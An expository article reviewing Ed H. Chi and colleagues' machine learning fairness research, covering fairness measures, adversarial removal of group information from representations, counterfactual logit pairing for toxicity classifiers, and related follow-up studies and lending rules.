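# Ed H. Chi's machine learning fairness research: adversarial and reweighting methods

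## Ed H. Chi's part in the research and the fairness measures it uses

Machine learning fairness is a field of computer science that studies models whose errors or decisions harm some social groups more than others. Much of the work concerns classifiers, programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into categories, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether an online comment is abusive. Between 2017 and 2020, Ed H. Chi, Alex Beutel and other researchers, most of them at Google, wrote three papers on training fairer classifiers when information about group membership is scarce or missing.

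Chi is VP of Research at Google DeepMind, where, according to his website, he leads work on large language models, reasoning and recommendation. He joined Google in 2011 from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his YouTube work between 2015 and 2017 included "model fairness improvements", and from October 2017 to April 2021 he led a 70-person team in Google Brain that worked on responsible machine learning, among other subjects. The three papers date from those years. Chi is listed last on Beutel, Chen and colleagues' *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) and Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues' *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), and fifth of six on Garg, Perot and colleagues' *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018).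 Beutel is an author on all three. In this field, the senior researcher on a project is usually listed last. Sahaj Garg and Preethi Lahoti, who are listed first on the two later papers, did the work as interns at Google. The order of names does not show who had which idea, so the results belong to the authors jointly.

### Missing group labels

A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, that should not worsen how a model treats someone. Most earlier methods for making a classifier fairer required this attribute for the people in the training data, and some also required it for each prediction. Beutel and colleagues argued that it is unavailable in many settings. A recommender system that predicts whether a user will click on an item often lacks the user's race or age, and the item's topic or language may be just as hard to determine. The shortage is worse for small groups. If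 a group makes up 5% of examples, a team has to label about 20,000 random examples to find 1,000 from that group.

Garg and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. Their sensitive attribute was the group a comment mentions, which they could identify with a list of identity words, without knowing who wrote the comment.

Lahoti and colleagues addressed the hardest case, in which developers have no group labels at any stage, and wrote that it arises for privacy and legal reasons. Their legal example is American consumer lending, where a creditor must not discriminate but may not collect the data that would reveal discrimination. They cited section 1002.5 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is now written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, which is still in force,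 a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction.

The exceptions narrow the example somewhat. A creditor may ask in order to test its own compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer. Lenders must ask, for monitoring purposes, when someone applies for certain loans secured on their home, and many small-business lenders must ask too. A mortgage lender will therefore often have group labels to audit a model, although the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* restricts what it may consider when judging creditworthiness. An issuer of ordinary consumer credit cards will mostly have no labels outside a self-test, so it fits the situation in the 2020 paper much better.

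The other half of the dilemma, the duty to be fair, has changed since 2020. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* still forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. But on April 22, 2026, the agency issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from the regulation, as summarized in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lending practice with a discriminatory effect could be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, if it had no legitimate business justification. The rule's effective date was July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's briefing *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on October 29 to stop the changes, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the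 second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Most of the fairness measures in the three papers compare results between groups, much as the effects test did, so the new rule removes one legal reason for American lenders to care about them.

There is some evidence that the shortage of labels extended beyond lending. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and then surveyed 267 people in the industry. Many interviewees could collect demographic data only at a coarse level, such as a region or a school, if at all. A few teams had tried to audit their products with the coarse data but quickly gave up for lack of time and money. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed applicants' sex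 and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it. In the survey, 70% of those who got the question said that tools for auditing fairness without individual demographics would be at least "very" useful.

That figure may not be representative, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had already drawn press coverage for bias, so their interviewees may have cared about fairness more than most. The question was also about auditing, or finding out whether a model is unfair, whereas the three Google papers mainly offer ways to train a model. When teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, they had most often collected more training data. The survey supports the claim that labels were often missing, but it gives weaker support to the idea that practitioners wanted a new training algorithm.

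### Group measures of fairness

A team that wants a fairer classifier must first choose what to equalize, and the common choices conflict. In this section, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the model's prediction and Z is the sensitive attribute, each coded 0 or 1. The "positive" class is the one coded 1, whether or not that outcome is desirable. In data on criminal records, for example, a positive prediction can mean that a person is predicted to be arrested again.

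Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)

Equality of opportunity applies the same comparison only to people whose true label is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = 0)

Beutel and colleagues took this second definition from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. The same paper defines equalized odds, which is stricter because it requires equal true negative rates as well as equal true positive rates. This means that people whose true label is negative must have the same chance of a correct prediction whichever group they belong to.

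An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, here 60% for A and 30% for B. A perfect classifier approves everyone in both groups who would repay and rejects everyone who would default, so equality of opportunity and equalized odds both hold. Demographic parity fails, because the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The table compares this outcome with two ways of equalizing the approval rates, assuming that the lender still ranks applicants perfectly within each group.

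| Policy | Approved, A / B | Repayers approved, A / B | Defaulters refused, A / B | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 60 / 30 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 |
| Approve 45 from each group | 45 / 45 | 75% / 100% | 100% / 79% | 30 |
| Approve 60 from each group | 60 / 60 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 57% | 30 |

If the lender approves 45 people in each group, it refuses 15 in group A who would have repaid and lends to 15 in group B who will default. If it approves 60 in each, demographic parity and equality of opportunity both hold, but equalized odds does not, because the lender gives loans to 30 defaulters in group B and to none in group A. No common approval rate leads to fewer than 30 mistakes. If the lender approves r people from each group, it makes at least (60 − r) + (r − 30) = 30 mistakes when r is between 30 and 60, and more when r is outside that range.

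The example's case against demographic parity assumes that the labels are true, but real labels often record what an institution did to people rather than what those people did. If the police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a classifier that predicts arrests perfectly will satisfy equality of opportunity while reproducing the difference in policing. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, but it treats every difference in base rates as something to remove, including differences that are real and relevant. The statistics alone cannot show whether a difference is real or comes from biased labels. As Garg and colleagues note, Hardt, Price and Srebro themselves showed that measures of this kind cannot distinguish some reasonable uses of group identity from unreasonable ones.

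### Max-min fairness and AUC

Lahoti and colleagues chose a goal that does not ask for equality at all. Max-min fairness means making the results of the worst-served group as good as possible, even if gaps between groups remain. In their notation, the best model h* in a set of candidates H is

h* = arg max over h in H of ( min over s in S of U_s(h) )

where S is the set of groups and U_s(h) is the expected utility of the model for group s, in practice some measure of its accuracy there. Suppose that one model is right 80% of the time for both groups, and another is right 95% of the time for one group and 82% for the other. A parity measure favors the first model. Max-min fairness favors the second, because its worst-served group does better.

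The principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society. Applying it to a classifier's accuracy is an analogy. The analogy is most convincing in the cases the paper names, health care and face recognition, where making a system worse for one group doesn't help anyone else. It is less convincing when people compete for something scarce, such as a fixed number of jobs. An applicant may lose out because the model is more accurate for members of another group, even if it is also slightly more accurate than before for the applicant's own group.

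They measured utility by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model gives two positives the scores 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful because it does not reward trivial predictions. In a dataset where 23% of people have high incomes, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 77% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. AUC also does not require choosing a cutoff score above which a prediction counts as positive.

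This last convenience becomes a drawback when AUC is used to measure fairness, because an AUC computed separately for each group compares people only with others in their own group. Suppose a model scores positives in group A at 0.9 and negatives at 0.6, but positives in group B at 0.5 and negatives at 0.2. The AUC is a perfect 1 in both groups. Yet a lender that approves everyone above 0.55 would accept all of group A and nobody from group B, which violates demographic parity and equality of opportunity as badly as possible. A high AUC for the worst-served group therefore shows that the model can rank that group's members, but not how they will fare under a single cutoff for everyone.

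### The datasets and the three methods

The 2017 and 2020 papers report results on public datasets with one row per person. Adult contains US census income records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. LSAC contains law school admission records from a study by the Law School Admission Council, used to predict whether a student will pass the bar exam. COMPAS contains criminal histories, used to predict whether an offender will be arrested again within two years. Beutel and colleagues used only Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, while Lahoti and colleagues used all three, with groups formed from combinations of race and sex.

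Adult has the same unequal base rates as the invented lender. Beutel and colleagues reported that 30.6% of the men in it earned more than $50,000, against 16.5% of the women. The 16.5% looks like a mistake, because the researchers also wrote that men make up 67% of the dataset and women only 15% of the high earners, which together imply a rate of about 11% for women. At that rate, even a perfect classifier would miss demographic parity on Adult by about 20 percentage points.

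Beutel and colleagues trained a second model, called an adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from a neural network's intermediate values, and trained the network to make those predictions fail. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty that grows when swapping one identity term for another changes a comment's score. Lahoti and colleagues used an adversary that has no access to group labels and puts more weight on the kinds of training examples that the classifier gets wrong.

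## Removing group information from a model with an adversary

A classifier can treat groups differently even when it never receives the sensitive attribute, because other features often predict that attribute. To address this, Beutel and colleagues trained a neural network in 2017 to keep as little information about the group as possible in its representation, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making its prediction. If nothing in the representation distinguishes men from women, no prediction based on it can distinguish them either.

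Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey had already proposed an adversary for this purpose in 2015, and the 2017 paper describes its training procedure as closely related to theirs. Its newer contribution is a study of the adversary's training data, covering how much a team needs and how the data's composition determines which kind of fairness results.

### How the network and the adversary train together

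The network has three parts. The shared layers, g, turn an input x into a representation h = g(x). The prediction head, f, turns h into a prediction of the label y, such as high or low income. The adversary, a, is a second head that turns the same h into a prediction of the sensitive attribute z. The prediction head learns from the whole training set X, but the adversary learns only from S, the examples for which the developers know z. The joint objective is

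min [ Σ over (x, y) in X of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + Σ over (x, z) in S of L_Z(a(J_λ(g(x))), z) ]

where the losses L_Y and L_Z measure how wrong the two predictions are. Without the function J_λ, minimizing this sum would make the representation more revealing, because a representation that exposes z lowers the adversary's loss. J_λ reverses that effect. A neural network learns by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and then moving each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. J_λ passes h to the adversary unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. With a step size η, the weights θ of the three parts change as follows:

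- adversary: θ_a ← θ_a − η ∂L_Z/∂θ_a
- prediction head: θ_f ← θ_f − η ∂L_Y/∂θ_f
- shared layers: θ_g ← θ_g − η (∂L_Y/∂θ_g − λ ∂L_Z/∂θ_g)

The adversary learns to predict the group, while the shared layers change in the direction that makes its predictions worse. A larger λ removes more group information and usually lowers accuracy more. After training, the classifier needs only g and f, so it can run without data on anyone's group. By contrast, the correction Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 needs the sensitive attribute for every prediction.

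### How the adversary's data selects the fairness measure

Suppose the adversary fails completely, so that h is statistically independent of Z in S, the data the adversary learns from. The prediction Ŷ depends only on h, so it is also independent of Z in S. If S is a random sample of the whole population, the result is demographic parity. If S contains only examples with Y = 1, the independence holds only among them, and the result is equality of opportunity. If S contains only examples with Y = 0, the result is equal true negative rates across groups.

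The paper's example is a classifier that detects dangerous content and should not be biased by topic. If the adversary is trained only on harmless posts, the network has to treat harmless posts on all topics alike, but it can still learn that a particular slur makes a post on one topic dangerous.

Beutel and colleagues wrote that demographic parity follows if S contains both positive and negative examples. That condition is not quite enough, because the proportions also matter. Suppose S has equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women, and a perfect classifier's representation encodes only income. Half of the high earners and half of the low earners are women, so the adversary can do no better than chance and the classifier incurs no penalty. In the real population, the same classifier violates demographic parity by the full difference in base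 rates between men and women.

For the final predictions, independence in such a sample requires only that

TPR₁ + FPR₁ = TPR₀ + FPR₀

where TPR is a group's true positive rate and FPR is its false positive rate, the share of its negatives that the model wrongly labels positive. Equalized odds meets this condition, but so does a model with rates of 90% and 10% for men and 70% and 30% for women. A team that wants demographic parity can sample equal numbers from each group, but it has to keep each group's real share of positives.

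### The experiment on Adult

The researchers tested the method on the Adult census data, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and averaged each result over 10 training runs. The baseline, with no adversary, had an accuracy of 0.8233 and a parity gap of 0.1911, meaning it predicted a high income for men about 19 percentage points more often than for women. The gap between men and women in correct predictions was 0.1076 among low earners and 0.0589 among high earners.

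How bad the parity gap looks depends on the real difference in incomes between men and women. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, reported that 31.0% of the men in Adult and 11.3% of the women are high earners. This confirms that the 2017 paper's figure for women was a mistake. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity gap of 19.7 points, about the same as the baseline's.

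The researchers then varied the adversary's training data. Samples with equal numbers of men and women reduced all the gaps more than samples with the dataset's two-to-one ratio, and the results varied less from run to run, but accuracy fell further. As the theory predicts, the gap among high earners shrank most when the adversary was trained only on high earners, and the gap among low earners shrank most when it was trained only on low earners. Samples with equal numbers of high and low earners helped on every measure. If these samples held equal numbers in all four combinations of sex and income, the improvement in demographic parity was a side effect and does not confirm the theory.

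In most settings, 500 examples with known sex, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a significant effect. This is the paper's most useful result for a team with few group labels. However, a balanced sample of 500 needs 250 people from the smaller group, and if that group is rare, finding them can still mean labeling thousands of people.

### What a beaten adversary guarantees

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, showed what the method could guarantee if the adversary were as good as possible. They scored the adversary by adding the share of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. They proved that the best possible adversary's score is at least as large as the parity gap of any classifier built on the representation. This is because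 an adversary can use any classifier's decision, or the opposite of that decision, as its guess of the group, and one of these two guesses has a score equal to the classifier's parity gap.

For equalized odds, Madras and colleagues also gave the adversary the true label and weighted the four combinations of group and label equally. This closes the loophole described above, because an adversary with access to the true label can detect that 90% of truly positive men get a positive prediction, compared with only 70% of truly positive women. They also showed that the loss used in the 2017 paper can misdirect an adversary when one group is much larger, which probably explains why balanced samples worked better in that paper.

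The guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, and training may not produce one. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the network's representations. They used dialect as a proxy for race. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance because half of the tweets came from each group, so the removal appeared complete. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from the same representations. The attacker had the same design and training data as the adversary, but it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%.

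Under the scoring rule of Madras and colleagues, an attacker with 56% accuracy on equal-sized groups scores 0.12. The attacker is therefore itself a classifier with a parity gap of 12 percentage points, built on a representation that had seemed free of group information. Elazar and Goldberg reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% by using five adversaries at once, but with ten the network could no longer learn the sentiment task. None of the remedies they tried removed the group information completely.

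Dialect is a hard case because it shows in almost every word. The leak also matters less to a team that controls the final classifier, because the team can measure that classifier's gaps directly on a labeled test set. It is a bigger problem for a team that gives the representation to others and promises that whatever they build on it will be fair, which is the use Madras and colleagues had in mind. On health records from more than 60,000 patients, they trained a representation to hide whether a patient was over 70, then trained ordinary classifiers on it to predict ten types of insurance claim. On seven of the ten tasks, their representation gave the fairest results of the five approaches they compared.

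Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no representation that permits useful decisions can guarantee demographic parity for every population. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a possible population in which it accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. Even with a fixed population, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and allow perfect accuracy on both, unless the groups have equal base rates in each task.

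These are worst cases. Lechner and colleagues explained that they do not contradict the positive results, because the designers in those studies had data from the population in which fairness was later measured. The 2017 experiment meets that condition. A lender whose applicants change from year to year would not have data from its future applicants, so it would have to measure its fairness gaps again and probably retrain its model.

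### The price of demographic parity

Even with a perfect adversary, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make mistakes when the two groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon proved that its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The invented lender's minimum of 30 mistakes is a special case. The bound holds because a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and the share of its members whom the classifier labels positive. With base rates b₀ and b₁ and the same positive share p in both groups, the error rates add up to at least |b₀ − p| + |b₁ − p|, which is never less than |b₀ − b₁|.

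In Adult this minimum is 0.197, so at least one sex must have an error rate of nearly 10%. If a parity gap remains, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon trained a larger network on Adult with increasingly heavy weights on the adversary:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
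| 1 | 0.113 | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 20.1% | 36.0% |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by less than one point. The bound had little effect here because the ordinary model already made more mistakes than the minimum. It would matter more for a very accurate classifier, which would have to lose accuracy to reach parity. A weight of 50 added 3.5 points of error and hardly reduced the gap, which is a separate problem from the bound. The bound does not apply to an adversary trained only on positive examples, because a perfect classifier satisfies equality of opportunity.

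### From the adversary to a simpler penalty

Training two opposed models at once is also unstable. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained image classifiers 16 times with the same data, settings and random seed, so only the software's behavior differed between runs. With gradient reversal, one measure of unfairness ranged from 21.3% to 33.1%. On another measure, the method averaged 8.7%, worse than the baseline's 7.4%, but its best run scored 6.1%, so a researcher who trained each model only once could have wrongly reported an improvement.

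Google's researchers met the same problem in a working product. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019), with Chi as last author, describes a classifier that predicted whether an item broke a product's policy. The product acted against every item that scored above a threshold, so a false positive harmed a user who had followed the rules. A few users had shared their demographics, which the team could use to train and test the classifier but not when running it. In the original linear model, the group the paper calls Group 1 had a false positive rate 5.3 times that of everyone else.

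Part of this difference came from the items themselves. Group 1 had more items that followed the policy but came close to breaking it, and human raters were unsure about them too. The researchers therefore defined conditional equality, which compares false positive rates only between items with the same average human rating A:

gap = Σ over a of p_a [ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 0, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0, A = a) ]

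Here p_a is the weight the team gives to each rating level. If raters judge one group's items more harshly, the measure misses that bias because it compares items with equal ratings. The researchers acknowledged that they had assumed the ratings were unbiased.

In the later results, the linear model had a ratio of 2.62, presumably because these results take the ratings into account. Replacing it with a neural network reduced the ratio to 1.44, and adding an adversary reduced it to 1.04. Because the adversary was hard to train reliably, the team instead tried a penalty equal to λ times the absolute correlation between an item's score and its group, computed over items that follow the policy. With the penalty, the ratio was 1.05, and training was more stable and needed no second model.

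The penalty has a weaker theoretical basis. With two groups, the correlation is zero whenever their average scores are equal. If every harmless item from one group scores 0.3, while those from the other group score 0 or 0.6 equally often, the averages match, but a threshold of 0.5 gives false positive rates of 0% and 50%. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (2019) defined a broader collection of such penalties, called MinDiff, and studied versions that compare the groups' whole score distributions. As *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) sets it out, the total loss is

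L = L_P + λ · MMD(scores given Z = 0 and Y = 1, scores given Z = 1 and Y = 1)

where L_P is the ordinary loss and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a measure of distance between two distributions. A suitable version of it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it would detect the difference in this example. Google released MinDiff to outside developers in November 2020, in a library for the machine learning framework TensorFlow, as Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) announced.

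A smaller gap did not always mean fewer mistakes for the disadvantaged group. For a second group in the production study, the correlation penalty lowered the ratio to 1.11, but the group's false positive rate did not fall, so the rate for other users must have risen. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found the same pattern in tests of eight mitigation methods on tabular data, where gains for one group came with losses for another.

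### Rankings and new populations

These measures require a threshold that separates positive from negative predictions, and a recommender system has none. An item with a 60% predicted chance of a click may be at the top of one user's list and far down another's. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, including Chi, 2019) instead measures how often a system ranks an item that the user clicked above a relevant item that the user did not click. The groups here consist of items, such as posts by people of a given background.

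The overall rate can hide a preference for one group. In an example from the paper, a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B. In one case the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1. In the other it is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. Both times, the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from group B, while B1 ranks above none from group A. The researchers therefore measured accuracy within groups and between groups separately, among items that users had engaged with equally after the click.

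Ordinary click records would bias these measurements, because users rarely click on items that the system ranks low. For a small share of requests, the team put two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third positions, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. A training penalty based on these comparisons significantly reduced the gap between groups in a large production system.

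All of these methods need some group labels from the population where the model will run. In *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019), Schumann, Wang and colleagues, including Chi, asked whether labels from elsewhere could help, for example whether correcting a model for sex also makes it fairer by race. They proved an upper limit on the gap between two groups' false positive rates in the new setting. The limit is the sum of the gap in the old setting, a measure of how much each group's negative examples differ between the settings, and terms for sampling error and for how well one model can fit both settings. The two groups count equally, so a close match for the majority cannot make up for a poor match for the minority.

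They then added a penalty that pulls the old and new settings together, and tested it on Adult and on COMPAS, the data on repeat arrests. With 1,000 labeled people of each race but only 50 of each sex, the gap between men and women in Adult fell to 0.008, compared with 0.035 for a model that used only the labels for sex. The transfer penalty gave the smallest gap in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset, direction and sample size. Two of the three exceptions had 1,000 labels per group in the new setting, where transfer is less needed. Each figure is the smallest gap a method achieved across the hyperparameters tried, which probably favors the transfer method because it has one more to vary.

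*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared methods that change the training data, the objective or the outputs with a newer approach, prompting a large language model to make fair predictions. The older methods consistently did better on real tabular datasets. This result applies to the older methods in general, not to gradient reversal specifically. In Google's own production test, gradient reversal did no better than a penalty that was easier to train.

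## Making a toxicity classifier treat identity terms alike

Garg and colleagues studied a classifier that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Lucas Dixon and colleagues had already traced such errors to the training data, where words like "gay" occur relatively often in comments that raters labeled toxic. A classifier trained on that data gives a comment a higher toxicity score for containing the word, so a site that relies on the classifier may remove harmless comments about gay people.

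Because a program can find and replace identity words, the researchers could swap the word, compare the two scores and train the classifier to reduce the difference, without needing an adversary.

### Swapping a word and changing an identity

For a comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of copies made by exchanging one identity term for another from a fixed list. A classifier f satisfies counterfactual token fairness (CTF) if

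|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every copy x′ in Φ(x)

where ε is the largest difference the developers will accept. The CTF gap of a comment is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over its copies, and the gap of a dataset is the average over all comments that have copies. If the only swap is between "gay" and "straight", the two sentences above have a gap of 0.96.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still fail this test. Suppose one identity term appears only in comments about sports and another only in comments about politics. The classifier could label every real comment correctly but mislabel all of them once the identity terms are swapped.

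The word "counterfactual" comes from a more ambitious definition. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, asked whether a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. In symbols, for every outcome y and every other group z′,

P(Ŷ_{Z←z} = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ_{Z←z′} = y | X = x, Z = z)

Here X is what the developers observe about the person, and Ŷ_{Z←z′} is the prediction after a causal model changes the sensitive attribute Z to z′. The causal model has to specify what else would change. For example, if an applicant's sex affected her work history, changing her sex in the model would also change her work history. Swapping a word in a comment needs no causal model and leaves the rest of the comment unchanged.

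Critics of the causal definition object that one can't change a person's identity while keeping the rest of the person fixed. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes the argument, race and gender shape so much of a life that it makes little sense to call two people identical except for their race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, listed ten assumptions that people should check before using counterfactuals to protect a group, according to *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023). Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that experiments can at least vary one aspect of race. For example, randomizing the names on job applications changes the race an employer perceives.

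Garg and colleagues replied that they change only words in a text, not anyone's identity. This answers the objection about what the swap means, since replacing "gay" with "straight" is a well-defined operation. But deciding which pairs of comments deserve the same score still requires the social knowledge that the critics asked for, because it depends on how people use the words.

### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

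The simplest of the three remedies in the paper is blindness, which replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, so the CTF gap for those terms is zero. But other clues to the identity remain. In "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", blindness replaces "Christians" and "Jews" but leaves "church" and "temple".

Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of comments to the training data and gives each copy the label of the original. Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) instead adds a penalty to the training loss:

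Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E[ |g(x) − g(x′)| ]

The sums run over the training comments, J is the ordinary loss, and E is the average over the swapped copies x′. The logit g(x) is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. To save computation, the researchers used one randomly swapped copy of each comment at a time.

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). For the opening pair, the logits are about 3.89 and −3.89, so the difference is 7.78. With λ = 1, the penalty for this pair is 7.78, about twice the ordinary loss of about 3.91 for scoring the harmless sentence about gay people at 0.98. The penalty is 0.39 with λ = 0.05 and 38.9 with λ = 5.

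Small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are also much larger in logits. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999 are only 0.019 apart, but their logits differ by about 3. The penalty does not depend on the label. It is zero whenever the two scores match, even if both are wrong, and only the ordinary loss corrects such errors.

After training with λ = 5, the classifier scored both sentences at 0.14. Augmentation left them at 0.82 and 0.11. Blindness scored both at 0.61, and gave the same score to "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim", which the baseline had scored at 0.28 and 0.46. At a cutoff of 0.5, blindness would wrongly classify all four sentences as toxic, compared with one for the baseline, even though its CTF gap is zero.

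### What the experiment found

The researchers trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on a private set of comments from another forum, where identity terms are more common. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 other single words and three two-word terms. They measured the CTF gap only on comments of at most ten words or punctuation marks, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Each result is an average over 10 training runs.

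The CTF gaps in the table are for nontoxic comments. The last two columns show how much the true negative rate (TNR) and true positive rate (TPR) differ between comments that mention different groups, averaged over all pairs of terms. A true positive is a toxic comment that the classifier catches.

| Method | CTF gap, training terms | CTF gap, held-out terms | TNR gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
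| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

CLP nearly closed the gap for the terms it trained on. Augmentation, whose loss doesn't directly compare the two scores, barely reduced it. On nontoxic sentences built from templates, augmentation raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

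With λ = 5, CLP cut the gap by almost 99% for the training terms but by only about a sixth for held-out terms. In practice, the method does little to protect groups that developers leave off their list.

AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. This is limited reassurance because the researchers measured AUC on all the Wikipedia test comments. Identity terms are rarer there, so changes in how the classifier treats them would have little effect on AUC.

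On comments that mention a group, stronger penalties made the classifier better at passing harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones. At λ = 5, the TNR gap fell by half, but the TPR gap rose from 0.082 to 0.112, so the classifier caught abuse less evenly across groups. With the weakest penalty, λ = 0.05, the CTF gap fell by half, the TNR and TPR gaps both shrank, and the held-out gap was almost as low as with λ = 5. This looks like the best setting in the table for a team that cares about catching abuse as well as passing harmless comments.

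### When the two comments should score differently

"That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues called such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that has to score both sentences alike must either miss the insult, which hurts the more vulnerable group, or flag the harmless sentence.

They expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among nontoxic comments, so they trained one version of CLP with the penalty on those comments only. Swapping the identity term in a harmless comment usually leaves it harmless, although a comment about "black power" may become toxic when it refers to "white power". But when a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps make it harmless.

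The restriction had little effect. On toxic comments, the baseline's CTF gap was 0.241. With λ = 1, ordinary CLP reduced it to 0.010 and the restricted version to 0.029, so the classifier still gave nearly equal scores to pairs that should differ. This happened because the network represents each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses wherever the word occurs. At λ = 5, the restricted penalty raised the average similarity between the embeddings of identity terms from 0.25 in the baseline to 0.81, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Since the network uses the same embeddings in harmless and toxic comments, the penalty made the terms more alike in both.

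Asymmetric pairs explain only part of the lost detection. Among test comments with identity terms, the baseline caught 83 toxic ones that CLP with λ = 5 missed, while CLP was right about 20 others that the baseline got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual. A likely explanation for the other 56 is that the baseline raised the score of any comment with an identity term, which pushed some borderline abuse over the cutoff of 0.5. If so, CLP removed that boost, and a lower cutoff might recover some of those comments but would also flag more harmless ones.

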